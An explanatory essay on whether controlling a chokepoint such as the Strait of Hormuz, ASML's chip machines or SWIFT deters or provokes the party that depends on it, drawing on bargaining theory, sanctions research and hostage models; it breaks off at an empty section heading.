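# Does controlling a critical chokepoint deter or provoke the party that depends on it?

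## What is a chokepoint, and what would it mean for one to deter or provoke?

A chokepoint is a point that a flow of goods, money, data or computing power must pass through, with no good substitute in the short run. The controller is the party that can open or close it, and the dependent party is the one that would lose most from a closure. Straits and canals are the oldest examples. Newer ones include pipelines, refined minerals, the networks banks use to move money, and the machines that make advanced computer chips. Political scientists call exploiting such a position in a network "weaponized interdependence", a term that Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* takes from a 2019 article by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman.

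Scholars disagree about how a chokepoint affects the party that depends on it. A country that needs a supplier has a reason not to quarrel with it, but it also has a reason to resent the supplier's power and to end it, by building its own supply or, at worst, by going to war.

### A strait and a machine

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the standard example of a physical chokepoint. It is 54 kilometres wide at its narrowest, with shipping channels only two miles wide, according to the International Energy Agency's factsheet *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Tankers carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day through it in 2025, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines that could carry another 3.5 to 5.5 million barrels a day around the strait, but the remaining 14 million or more have no other route.

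Iran, on the northern shore of the Strait of Hormuz, is the party that can threaten to close it. Both exporters and buyers depend on the strait. Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain ship nearly all their oil exports through it, and about 80 percent of what passes through goes to Asia. Iran also ships its own oil this way, some 2.4 million barrels a day in 2025, so closing a chokepoint can also hurt the party that controls it.

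In the production of the most advanced computer chips, for example, a party that controls one stage depends on others at another stage. Few firms can make these chips, and the best known, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), cannot do so without machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Pham and Scholten (2026) point out in *The Chain of Peace* that ASML needs German optics and light sources. TSMC also needs American design software and Japanese chemicals.

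The "short run" in the definition can last years. A tanker can change course in an afternoon, but ASML "cannot simply be recreated overnight" (Campanella and Haigh, 2025), and the assessments that Pham and Scholten cite put a working Chinese version of its machine no earlier than 2030. Owning a chokepoint also doesn't necessarily mean controlling it. ASML builds the machines, but the Dutch government restricts their export, and it tightened the rules under pressure from Washington.

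China is the dependent party here, and Chinese commentators also use the word "chokepoint" to describe their position. Defense One (2024) reports that in 2018 the government's *S&T Daily* named 35 "chokepoint" technologies that held the country back. Eight concerned designing and manufacturing advanced chips.

*Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, a chapter of an online textbook on economic coercion, sets four conditions for a strategic chokepoint: a few places or firms dominate production, engineers cannot easily replace the product, important industries cannot run without it, and new capacity takes a long time to build. Many imports do not meet these conditions. The United States buys its coffee and bananas mostly from abroad, but other sellers are easy to find, and no army or power grid depends on either product. Some famous sea passages also fail the test. The US Energy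 Information Administration uses "chokepoint" for any narrow channel on a busy sea route that is critical to energy security, but its *Amid regional conflict, the Strait of Hormuz remains critical oil chokepoint* (2025) notes that ships can bypass most of them, often by taking a much longer route.

### Holding, threatening and closing

The controller of a chokepoint can hold it and do nothing, threaten a cut-off (an actual closure or denial of access), or carry one out. The dependent party faces a different choice in each case, so a single answer to "deter or provoke?" is unlikely to cover all three.

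The United States held a chokepoint in finance long before it made much use of it. World capital markets relied on the dollar, but Drezner recounts that Treasury officials at first resisted using that position for sanctions because they thought sanctions would do more harm than good, and were later surprised by how powerful the sanctions were. A dependent party may hardly notice a chokepoint that nobody uses, and Drezner suggests that a long record of restraint puts it further at ease. An unused chokepoint can still give the controller leverage, because the dependent party can work out what it stands to lose. Leverage here means whatever the controller can obtain because the dependent party would rather concede than lose access.

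A threat makes that loss explicit and ties it to the other party's conduct. In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of threats. Deterrence means keeping a party from doing something by the prospect of a loss, and compellence means using that prospect to make a party do something or stop something it is already doing. Schelling illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road can wait, leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide. To make the parked car move, the other driver has to go so fast that he can no longer stop, which is much harder to arrange.

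A party that controls a chokepoint can use it to deter or to compel. Threatening to stop supplying machines if a country invades is deterrence. Withholding oil until the country withdraws its troops is compellence, which, unlike the first threat, leaves open how far the troops must withdraw, by when, and what happens afterwards.

Either kind of threat needs an assurance, a believable promise that a party that complies will be spared the threatened harm. Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also understands that standing still is safe. The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows what happens without such an assurance. Hackers locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The threat was credible because the hackers had already carried it out, but victims had little reason to think that payment would bring their files back.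 A week later only about three hundred had paid, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book on coercion.

Fear of a closure can do damage even when traffic keeps moving. The price of Brent crude rose from $69 to $74 a barrel between 12 and 13 June 2025, amid fighting in the region, although the EIA had seen no blockage in the Strait of Hormuz.

The situation changes again when the controlling party actually cuts off access. Schelling compared a blockade to a landlord who wants a tenant out and turns off the water instead of throwing the furniture into the street. Nobody is hurt at first, the harm builds slowly, and the tenant decides when to give in. Such slow pressure is less likely than an invasion to start a fight.

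But once the controller cuts off supply, it can no longer threaten to do so. It can only offer to restore supply, which works only if the dependent party believes the offer. Meanwhile, that party has a strong reason to find other sources. China withheld rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial uses, from Japan during a dispute in 2010. Drezner counts this as one of the rare cases in which China seems to have used such leverage successfully, but adds that it weakened China's ability to coerce in the long run.

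A chokepoint can also be partly closed. Nine months into the 2026 Hormuz crisis, about 32 ships a day were crossing with American help, compared with an average of 138 vessels a day in 2025, according to the Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). The two counts do not cover quite the same traffic.

### What the dependent party can do

A dependent party has four broad responses: it can comply, retaliate at another chokepoint, substitute, or use force.

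Compliance gets less attention than it deserves, perhaps because there is little to tell when it happens. By June 1945, French troops had occupied a valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and in Schelling's account "the message brought results".

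A party can retaliate if it controls something the other side needs. China lacks ASML's machines but dominates rare earths, and it has restricted their export, mostly in reaction to American measures, as Pham and Scholten describe. In 2025 it extended its controls to dealings outside its borders.

Substitution means replacing the controlled supply through other suppliers, other routes, stockpiles or domestic production. Oil flows through the Bab el-Mandeb, the southern entrance to the Red Sea, fell from 9.3 million barrels a day in 2023 to 4.1 million in 2024, when attacks made the passage dangerous. Over the same period, flows around the Cape of Good Hope rose from 6.2 million to 9.3 million barrels a day (EIA 2026), and shipowners paid for the longer voyage. China's attempt to build its own chip industry is also substitution, but it is far more expensive and the results so far are uneven.

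Which response looks best depends on a party's outside option, which is what it can still get if the two sides reach no agreement. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, gives the example of an academic who negotiates her wage with one university while holding a firm offer from another. She will not work for less than the rival offer. A country with full oil tanks and a second pipeline has a similar fallback, while a country with neither is like an academic with no other job to fall back on.

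The last response is to use force, by seizing the chokepoint or another source of supply, or by attacking the controller. The dependent party may attack preventively, because it expects to be weaker later, as a country might if its fuel stocks were running down. It may also attack pre-emptively, because it believes the other side is about to strike. Schelling's warning about assurances is especially relevant to pre-emption, because a party that expects to be attacked whatever it does has a reason to strike first, and quickly.

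Many preventive attacks stem from a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it once its position improves. A rising state may promise today to be moderate in ten years, but nothing will hold it to that promise then. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War* group this problem with saving money and working out, where people who make a resolution may be less willing to keep it a few months later.

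"Provoke", as people use it in arguments about chokepoints, covers everything except compliance. That is a wide range. A tanker that goes round Africa costs its owner time and fuel. A domestic chip industry costs a government years of subsidy, and costs the controller customers and, in the end, leverage. A war can cost both of them far more than the chokepoint was ever worth. Someone who says that export controls have "provoked" China may mean only that China is building factories, and evidence for that is not evidence that the controls make war more likely. (They might, if the factories remove a reason for restraint, but that is a further step and needs its own argument.)

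The same chokepoint can deter one act and provoke another. Fear of losing Western machines might keep China from invading Taiwan while also driving it to spend heavily on replacing them, and Pham and Scholten argue that both are happening. It helps to identify which acts a chokepoint deters and which it provokes before asking which effect is larger.

### Two intuitions, each missing a condition

The older and more optimistic view is that nobody attacks a supplier they need. Dependence makes any breach more damaging, so both sides take care to avoid one. Drezner traces this view from Kant through Norman Angell, who wrote before the First World War, to the liberal theorists of the 1970s. Pham and Scholten apply it to chips, arguing that an army that seized TSMC's factories would destroy the production it wanted to capture. The machines there need foreign parts, software and chemicals, and ASML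 and TSMC have reportedly prepared a way to disable the most advanced ones remotely.

The argument that a chokepoint deters attack holds only if production would not survive the attack, so that the supply cannot be seized. Oil fields, farmland and mines keep producing after a conquest, so conquest is an outside option for the party that depends on them, though a bloody one. Pham and Scholten concede that if TSMC needed nothing from abroad, the incentives would favour an invasion.

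The opposing intuition is that nobody tolerates someone else controlling what they depend on. Realists, who see international politics as a contest among states with no authority above them, have long argued that dependence causes friction rather than goodwill. The classic case is Japan, which got about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* quotes President Roosevelt's wish in 1941 to "slip a noose around Japan's neck, and give it a jerk now and then". Japan attacked the United States that December.

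Yet countries often live with this kind of dependence. Bangladesh, India and Pakistan together bought almost two-thirds of their liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, the IEA calculates, and did not go to war over it. Whether dependence provokes a country also depends on whether the pressure will increase regardless of what that country does. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* grants that no theory of coercion fully explains the Pacific War, but reports that Japan's leaders came to think themselves "damned if you do, damned if you don't". They had lived with their dependence on American oil for years, and chose war after concluding that no concession would bring the oil back.

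## How much bargaining power does a chokepoint give?

Economists measure the controller's leverage as the difference between what access is worth to the dependent party and what its best alternative is worth. This difference helps determine the price the controller can charge for access.

### Splitting the gain

Suppose a port city's trade through a strait is worth 100 a year. If the strait closes, the city can send its goods overland, but the trade is then worth only 40. The controller of the strait earns nothing unless the trade goes through. The city is better off paying any toll below 60 than using the road, and the controller is better off with any toll above zero than with no traffic. If the two sides split the gain of 60 equally, the toll is 30 and the city keeps 70.

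If floods damage the road and cut the value of the overland trade to 10, the gap grows to 90, the toll rises to 45 and the city keeps 55. The controller gains 15 a year from damage to a road it doesn't own, although the strait and the trade through it are unchanged.

The equal split comes from the Nash solution, a standard result in bargaining theory, in which the toll is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. With a toll of t, the city gains 60 − t and the controller gains t, so the product is largest at t = 30. The result assumes that both sides are equally patient. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, warns that impatience matters as well as need, and that the party that needs the deal less may be in more of a hurry.

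A controller that could make one final offer and walk away might get almost the whole 60. A party will refuse any demand that leaves it worse off than losing access would, a limit that *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) calls the participation constraint. The controller can demand money, a vote at the United Nations, a change of policy or a promise not to trade with somebody else. During the Suez crisis the United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack, and the British government agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal.

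Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, point out that a dominant country gains power by making access more valuable as well as by making the alternatives worse. Either change widens the gap. Suppose the controller dredges the strait, so that passage is worth 120 while the road is still worth 40. The gap is now 80 and the toll is 40, but the city keeps 80, up from 70. It is more dependent but also better off. A controller that wrecked the road would also gain power, but at the city's expense. An outsider looking only at the size of the gap could not tell which the controller had done, though the city would presumably feel very differently about the two.

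### Hirschman and the small trading partner

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the first modern account of this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. He argued that both countries gain from trade, but one may be less able to do without it. If a small country sells most of its exports to a large one, a break in trade harms the small country far more than the large one.

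Hirschman called this the influence effect of trade. He also described a supply effect, in which a country uses trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases towards reliable partners. According to a column on interest.co.nz, countries that now stockpile rare earths and try to make more of their own semiconductors have the same motive.

Trade can produce the influence effect without a plan. In a passage Wagner quotes, Hirschman argued that German trade with south-eastern Europe began for ordinary economic reasons, because Germany and the countries there were all debtors with weak currencies. The trade made those countries dependent on Germany, and that dependence was already there for Hitler's government to use.

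Hirschman also proposed measuring the danger by squaring each partner's share of a country's trade and adding the squares. A country with one partner scores 1, and a country with four equal partners scores 0.25. Competition authorities now use this sum, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. As a measure of leverage, it fails to account for substitutes. A country gets the same score whether it buys all its bananas or all its chip-making machines from one seller, though bananas are easier to replace.

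Wagner's more basic objection was that dependence may explain why one side pays a high price, but doesn't show that the other side can also extract political favours. The port city in the earlier example already pays a toll of 30. Suppose the controller also wants the city's vote in some assembly, and that the vote would cost the city 10 to give and is worth 20 to the controller. The controller can cut the toll by 15 in exchange for the vote, which leaves each side 5 better off. If the vote is worth only 5 to the controller, no deal is possible, because the city wouldn't accept a discount of less than 10 and the controller wouldn't offer more than 5. These sums don't change when the road floods and the toll rises to 45, so the city's greater dependence doesn't make its vote any easier to buy.

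The objection is strong against a controller that already charges all it can. But many controllers let ships pass free or sell at the market price, and so have leverage they have never used. A controller that charges the city nothing can ask for the vote in place of the toll, and the city will agree to anything less harmful to it than the breakdown of the arrangement. Wagner accepts that a large state that sets its tariffs to get the most money out of its trade has no leverage left over for political influence. On this view, the controllers with the most political leverage are those that have been generous with access, and they use some of it up each time they raise the price.

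Hirschman later came to doubt his theory, for different reasons. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he suggested that a dependent country cares far more about the relationship than the dominant one does, and so works harder to escape it than the dominant country works to prevent the escape. If he was right, the imbalance that gives the controller its leverage also tends to reduce that leverage over time.

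### Hubs, and the law that governs them

Hirschman's theory concerns pairs of countries, in which the small country can at least look for another partner. In their article on weaponized interdependence, Farrell and Newman study networks in which nearly everybody deals with everybody else through the same few hubs. Leaving a hub is much harder than leaving a partner, because the other users have to leave too. Drezner treats this as the main difference between the two theories.

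Such hubs grow without anyone designing them as weapons. A service like a payment network becomes more useful as more people join it, so newcomers pick the largest one. SWIFT, the system that banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew this way. In the 1970s banks still arranged foreign transfers by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City, an American bank, developed a faster system. Its competitors and several European banks feared that they would come to depend on a rival's system, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative, put its headquarters near Brussels and sent the first message in 1977. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it, and almost every bank in the world now depends on it.

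According to Farrell and Newman, a state with power over a hub can use it in two ways. It can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Before the First World War, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how they might interrupt the shipments. Surveillance can help with a later cut-off because the controller learns who depends on what. It can also be valuable on its own, and the watched party may never know about it.

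Having a hub on its territory isn't enough to let a state collect information through it or cut others off from it. The state also needs legal authority over the organisation that runs the hub, and laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman compare finance with the internet. In finance, the United States and its allies can demand information from SWIFT and have it cut off a country's banks, as long as they agree among themselves. The internet is also more centralised than it looks, with about 300 cables carrying 97 percent of the traffic between continents. The United States has the authority to collect information from the companies at its centre, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of another country. The European Union's own privacy laws make surveillance harder for it, because they limit the data that internet companies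 may collect and keep.

The comparison rests on two cases, and Farrell and Newman describe it as a test of whether their argument is plausible. It does show that leverage can't be judged from location alone. Whoever controls the territory, cable or factory may still need a court order, a new statute or a friendly government in Brussels before blocking access.

### Why the last few percent matter most

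To turn the gap into a number, one has to know how well a buyer could manage with the suppliers that remain. Clayton and colleagues do this in a draft dated March 2026, with a formula from the economics of trade. Let w be the share of a country's foreign supply of some good that the controller can withhold. Let s be the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers, which measures how readily buyers switch: with s = 6, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price cuts its relative sales by about 6 percent. When the controller withholds its share, the price index of the foreign basket rises by the factor

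(1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

The price index is the cost of getting as much use from foreign supplies as before. It goes up even if the remaining sellers don't raise their prices, because their products are imperfect replacements for the missing ones.

The calculation uses s = 6 for goods and most services, and 1.78 for finance, where alternatives are hard to find. The table shows how much more the foreign basket would cost at each value.

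| Share withheld (w) | Cost factor with s = 6 | Cost factor with s = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85 percent | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95 percent | 1.82 | 47 |
| 99 percent | 2.51 | 367 |

With s = 6, the first 85 percentage points of control raise the buyer's cost by 46 percent. The next ten points add more than a third of the original cost, and the four after that add more than two-thirds. The increases grow because the buyer relies on the supply the controller doesn't have, and each further point of control removes a larger share of it. Going from 85 to 95 percent control cuts that supply from 15 percent of the total to 5 percent, and going from 95 to 99 cuts it to 1 percent. As it approaches zero, the cost of replacing the missing supply rises without limit.

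The effect is much more severe when the elasticity is low, as the last column shows. When s falls to 1, every supplier is indispensable, and a controller with a tiny share has as much power as one that controls everything. A single firm like ASML can therefore matter more than an entire industry of ordinary toolmakers.

The full measure of a country's loss starts with the higher price of foreign supplies. It also accounts for how much the country spends on each kind of good, how much of that comes from abroad and how far domestic producers can replace it. The loss is expressed as a fall in producers' profits, in log points, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small. These are some of Clayton and colleagues' estimates, based on 2019 data. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several other allies.

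| Country facing the cut-off | By the United States alone | By the American coalition | By China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 | 25.7 | 2.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 | 37.2 | 4.9 |
| Singapore | 6.2 | 34.0 | 7.8 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| India | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Russia | 0.8 | 7.9 | 1.8 |

Neighbours are the most exposed. The United States and China have little leverage over each other. The United States alone could inflict a loss of 0.6 points on China, and China could inflict a loss of 1.0 points on the United States. Both have large economies that make much of what they use.

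Almost all of China's power comes from goods. Finance accounts for less than a tenth of a point of the 6.8-point loss China could inflict on Vietnam. Finance matters much more to the United States, especially when its allies join in. It accounts for 26.6 points of the 37.2-point loss that this coalition could inflict on the United Arab Emirates. According to the paper, countries spend on average only about 5 percent of their outlay on financial services. Putting that and the other cross-country averages into the paper's formula gives a loss of about 7 points from a coalition cut-off in finance, against 11 points from a cut-off in everything else. The loss from finance is large for its share of spending because the coalition supplies 78 percent of the average country's foreign financial services but 54 percent of its other foreign inputs, and because finance is much harder to replace.

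These losses are smaller than they look. They concern profits, which make up about a fifth of income under the paper's assumptions, so the 13.8 points for Mexico come to less than 3 percent of national income. They also describe the medium run, after firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, and leave out the first weeks or months, when a chokepoint does the most harm. The measure ignores parts that reach a country inside other countries' products, such as the Chinese components in Vietnamese exports, and it can miss a narrow dependence because it lumps goods together in broad groups. China's score of 1.0 against the United States is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if American factories lost their rare earths, a possibility the paper raises.

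By the same formula, an alternative supplier with a 10 percent share may be enough to let a small or medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure in a sector that one coalition almost entirely controls. The paper concludes that countries could protect themselves cheaply by diversifying at a few chokepoints. In its model, however, countries cut too many ties when each acts alone, and a dominant power sometimes gains by committing to coerce less.

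### What a cut-off costs the controller and everyone else

The port city's controller had nothing to lose from a closure except the toll, but real controllers usually have more at stake. Suppose the controller also earns 20 a year by sending its own goods through the strait, and can't block the city's goods without blocking its own. If the talks fail, it loses that 20 as well, so splitting the gain equally now gives a toll of 20 instead of 30. If its own traffic were worth 60, as much as the city stands to lose, the toll would fall to zero. Iran is in a similar position because it sends its own oil through Hormuz.

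A threat that would hurt the controller is also harder to believe, because once the dependent party has refused, the controller may prefer to keep the trade going. Clayton and colleagues note that a controller facing many dependent parties over many years may carry out the threat anyway, accepting a loss now so that the others take its next threat seriously. The first party to refuse is therefore at greater risk of punishment, even when the dispute alone wouldn't justify the controller's loss.

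Leaks also limit a controller's power, because a cut-off raises the target's costs only as far as the controller can stop others from selling to it. When Western governments restricted purchases of Russian oil and gas after the invasion of Ukraine, China and India bought large quantities, and Clayton and colleagues think this made the measures less effective. The formula shows how much a small leak can matter on the supply side. If a controller tries to withhold 95 percent of an input but fails to stop sales worth 10 of those points, it withholds only 85 percent. With s = 6, the target's costs then rise by 46 percent instead of 82 percent.

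Controllers try to close leaks by recruiting or pressing other countries, which have interests of their own. When the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, many of its new penalties applied to foreign firms. Farrell and Newman recount that France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet." Allies' cooperation makes the coalition much more powerful than the United States alone, but they also bear some of the losses when that power is used.

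A controller also cannot always foresee who else will be hurt. According to Drezner, American measures under the first Trump administration threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, an outcome the administration had neither expected nor intended. Physical chokepoints can be even less selective. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet across the Middle East and South Asia. A state that cut them on purpose would have had little control over who lost service.

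### Testing the theory

The experiment in *Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2017) is the cleanest test of the claim that power comes from holding a position others can't go around. Participants acted as middlemen in a network between a buyer and a seller. They all set their prices for passing the goods along at the same time. The goods then took the cheapest route, provided its total price didn't exceed the value of the trade. The shape of the network varied between rounds. In some, certain middlemen lay on every possible path, while in others the buyer and seller could go around any one middleman.

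In the experiment, when some middlemen lay on every path between the buyer and seller, the middlemen together took most of the value of the trade. When other paths were available, competition kept the middlemen's prices low, and the buyer and seller kept most of the value. Trade usually went ahead in both cases, so middlemen at chokepoints didn't typically lose the trade by asking for too much. These results fit the toll example well, but the players could not build a new path, appeal to an ally or retaliate, and only money was at stake. The experiment supports the theory of how a chokepoint affects prices, but it doesn't show how a government would react to being charged those prices.

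The usual evidence on governments' bargaining power is the record of economic sanctions, which scholars have interpreted very differently. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott examined 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990) and counted 40 successes, about a third. Robert Pape reviewed the same 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He argued that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others. In eight he found no sign that the target had conceded what the sanctioning country wanted. He thought six did not really count as economic sanctions and three were impossible to judge.

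Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Hufbauer and his colleagues scored how far the target had moved and how much sanctions had contributed, so a case could count as a success even when other pressures had helped. Pape asked whether sanctions could succeed without force. His figure is more useful for deciding whether a country can rely on a cut-off in place of an army, while Hufbauer's older count is more useful for judging whether cutting off trade adds anything to a wider campaign.

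Both figures are averages that include many sanctions on goods the target can easily buy elsewhere, so neither measures the power of a chokepoint. The theory predicts that those sanctions will fail, so it also predicts a low average if sanctions at real chokepoints are rare. The low average would count against the theory only if sanctions at real chokepoints failed just as often as the rest.

Drezner pointed out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that counting imposed sanctions also misses the threats that worked, because a controller whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out. Suppose controllers make 100 threats and 60 targets give way at once. The other 40 hold out and face sanctions, and ten of them eventually concede. A scholar who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 25 percent, although coercion worked in 70 of the 100 cases. The sanctioned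 targets are also the hardest cases, because they are the ones most able to bear a cut-off or least willing to concede.

T. Clifton Morgan and his colleagues responded to this problem with the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which records threats as well as imposed sanctions. The version covering 1945 to 2005 has 1,412 cases. Comparing the success rates of threats and imposed sanctions still doesn't show that threats are the better tool, because the two groups contain different targets. Those that gave in to threats never had sanctions imposed. The data can also miss threats that a controller quietly dropped, which would make threats look more successful than they are. And if holding a chokepoint deters, it would most often do so by leading a dependent government to decide against a policy without telling anyone, and no dataset can record that.

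The record at particular chokepoints is mixed. Russia has used its gas pipelines to press its neighbours since the 1990s, and Drezner judges the results uneven. He suspects that pressure has produced fewer successes in energy and transport than in finance partly because governments run so much of the energy and transport networks. Countries are warier of joining a network that obviously belongs to a foreign state than one run by a cooperative of banks, such as SWIFT.

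Russia itself depended on the American coalition for financial services. After the West imposed sanctions in 2014, Russia built its own system for bank messages and bought fewer financial services from abroad. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the coalition's share of Russia's foreign financial services fell from about 93 percent to about 84 percent, and that this fall and the lower spending together roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia. They suggest that this loss of power may partly explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect. However, the trade figures are poor. Official sources rely heavily on estimates to fill the gaps, and one source shows hardly any decline in the coalition's share. Clayton and colleagues therefore call the evidence inconclusive and use the case to illustrate how their measure works.

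## When does dependence keep the peace?

A port city that would lose 60 a year if its strait closed has a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever controls it, but only if good behaviour keeps the strait open. Schelling thought every threat needs this assurance.

### The penalty for defiance

Let L be the dependent party's loss from a cut-off, and let G be what it would gain by defying the controller, say by seizing an island that both claim. Let q1 be the chance of a cut-off if it defies and q0 the chance if it complies, both as the dependent party sees them. Defiance brings in G and costs q1 × L on average, while compliance costs q0 × L. The party does better to hold back if

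(q1 − q0) × L > G

Suppose the controller charges no toll, so that the city would lose the full 60 in a closure, and suppose the island is worth 20. The city thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the controller would close the strait if the city took the island. It also sees a 10 percent chance of a closure even if it leaves the island alone, because governments change and controllers get greedy. Taking the island therefore raises the chance of a closure by 70 percentage points, and the expected penalty for defiance is 0.7 × 60 = 42. That is more than the island is worth, so the city doesn't take it.

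Now suppose the controller spends a year closing the strait to other ports on thin pretexts, and the city raises its estimate of q0 to 0.6. The expected penalty falls to 0.2 × 60 = 12, and taking the island becomes worthwhile. The strait is still as hard to replace and the controller is still as likely to punish an attack, but the city has much less to lose by attacking.

Tightening the chokepoint is a poor remedy, because the L needed to deter the city rises from 29 when q0 is 0.1 to more than 100 when q0 is 0.6. Resolve doesn't help much either. Even if the city were certain of punishment, the penalty would be 24, barely enough to deter it. Some ways of showing resolve also raise q0. If a controller closes the strait to a third party as a warning, q1 may rise, but q0 rises too if bystanders conclude that the controller closes straits freely. If both rise equally, the controller gains no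 deterrence.

Tolls also weaken deterrence, because a city that pays for passage has less to lose when passage stops. With a toll of 30, L is 30 and the penalty is 21, just above the value of the island. With a toll of 32, the penalty is 19.6, and the city attacks.

In the extreme case where q0 equals q1, no loss is large enough to deter the dependent party. Japan's leaders were close to this point in 1941, once they believed that no concession would restore their oil. The inequality also leaves out the motive for a preventive attack, which can outweigh a penalty that would deter the same party under stable conditions.

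### What makes a good hostage

The city's trade works as a hostage, something one party values and another can destroy or withhold to secure the first party's good behaviour. In Schelling's best-known example, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to give the kidnapper power over him, by confessing to something he could be blackmailed over or by committing such an act in front of the kidnapper.

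Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, models the idea as a game. An employer must decide whether to pay for a new employee's training. If she pays and he stays, both gain, but once trained he may get a better offer elsewhere. If she expects him to leave, she won't train him, and both miss out on that gain. Suppose he first buys a house near the office. If the expense and upheaval of moving would outweigh the benefit of the outside offer, he will stay, and she can safely train him.

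In general, the hostage has to be worth more to the person who gives it than that person would gain by cheating. Raub's basic model assumes that the employee always loses the hostage if he cheats (q1 = 1) and never otherwise (q0 = 0), which reduces the deterrence condition to L > G. In a dispute over a strait, only the controller enforces that rule, so much of the difficulty lies in those two probabilities.

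In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson examined what happens when the holder can't be trusted either. He observed that promises and threats both tend to rest on specialised, irreversible investments. Partners each make such investments to protect their relationship, while a rival makes them alone to get ahead of the other side, and a pipeline could serve either purpose.

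In later work, which Raub discusses, Williamson distinguished a hostage's value to the giver from its value to the holder. The employee's house is a good hostage in this respect because the employer has no use for it. A contract that makes the employee repay his training costs is riskier because the employer would get the money, so she might look for an excuse to claim it. Williamson called this danger the expropriation hazard.

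Chokepoints also differ in whether the controller can keep something by cutting off access. A controller that closes a strait gets nothing it can keep, and may lose its tolls. A controller that holds another country's foreign reserves in its banks could keep the money, so the owner has more reason to fear that it will find a pretext to do so. But if a city lets its road decay because a strait has always been open, the strait's controller can still exploit that dependence by raising the toll once the city has no other route.

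A hostage that is valuable to its holder makes the holder feel safer, because it compensates the holder if things go wrong. According to Raub, several experiments found that such compensation strongly increases trust and cooperation. The giver, however, feels safer with a hostage that is worthless to the holder.

Raub also considers hostages that people lose through no fault of their own, as when an employee who must repay the cost of his training falls ill and can't work. If this risk is high, even honest people will refuse to pledge anything very valuable. So a party may obey a controller and still want to stop depending on it.

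Suppose relying on the strait is worth 10 a year more to the city than keeping the road in good repair. Once the city has let the road go, it loses 60 if the strait closes. If the city behaves well, relying on the strait is therefore worth 10 − 60 × q0 to it, which is positive only if q0 is below one in six. But with q1 at 0.8 and the island worth 20, the city will leave the island alone as long as q0 is below about 0.47. Between those two values the city complies but regrets letting the road go, and a controller that looks only at the city's behaviour would miss that regret.

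### Exchanging hostages

If the holder of a chokepoint might abuse its position, the obvious protection is for each side to hold something of the other's. Raub and Williamson both see exchanging hostages as a way to limit cheating on both sides. *Reciprocity, Bilateralism, and Economic "Hostages"* (Beth and Robert Yarbrough, 1986) applies the idea to trade. No court can force a government to keep a trade agreement, so each side must stand to lose by breaking it.

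Suppose the controller would gain 15 by squeezing the city without cause and nothing restrains it, so the city puts q0 at 0.6. The controller then starts buying its grain through the city, and would lose 30 if the city stopped the shipments. If an unprovoked squeeze raises the chance of a stoppage from 0.1 to 0.8, it adds 0.7 × 30 = 21 to the controller's expected loss. This exceeds the gain of 15, so the controller no longer benefits from squeezing, and the city can lower its estimate of q0 to 0.1.

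But the grain also makes the controller less willing to punish real defiance, because the city might retaliate. If q1 falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the penalty for taking the island is 0.4 × 60 = 24, and deterrence still holds. If q1 falls to 0.4, the penalty is 18 and deterrence fails. Mutual dependence therefore strengthens the assurance but weakens the threat. It helps most when the dependent party mainly fears mistreatment, and may do harm when the dependent party already trusts the controller but is tempted by the island.

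The West's dependence on China's rare earths and China's dependence on the West's chip-making machines look like an exchange of this kind, although neither side became dependent in order to guarantee its good behavior.

### Hostages in the laboratory

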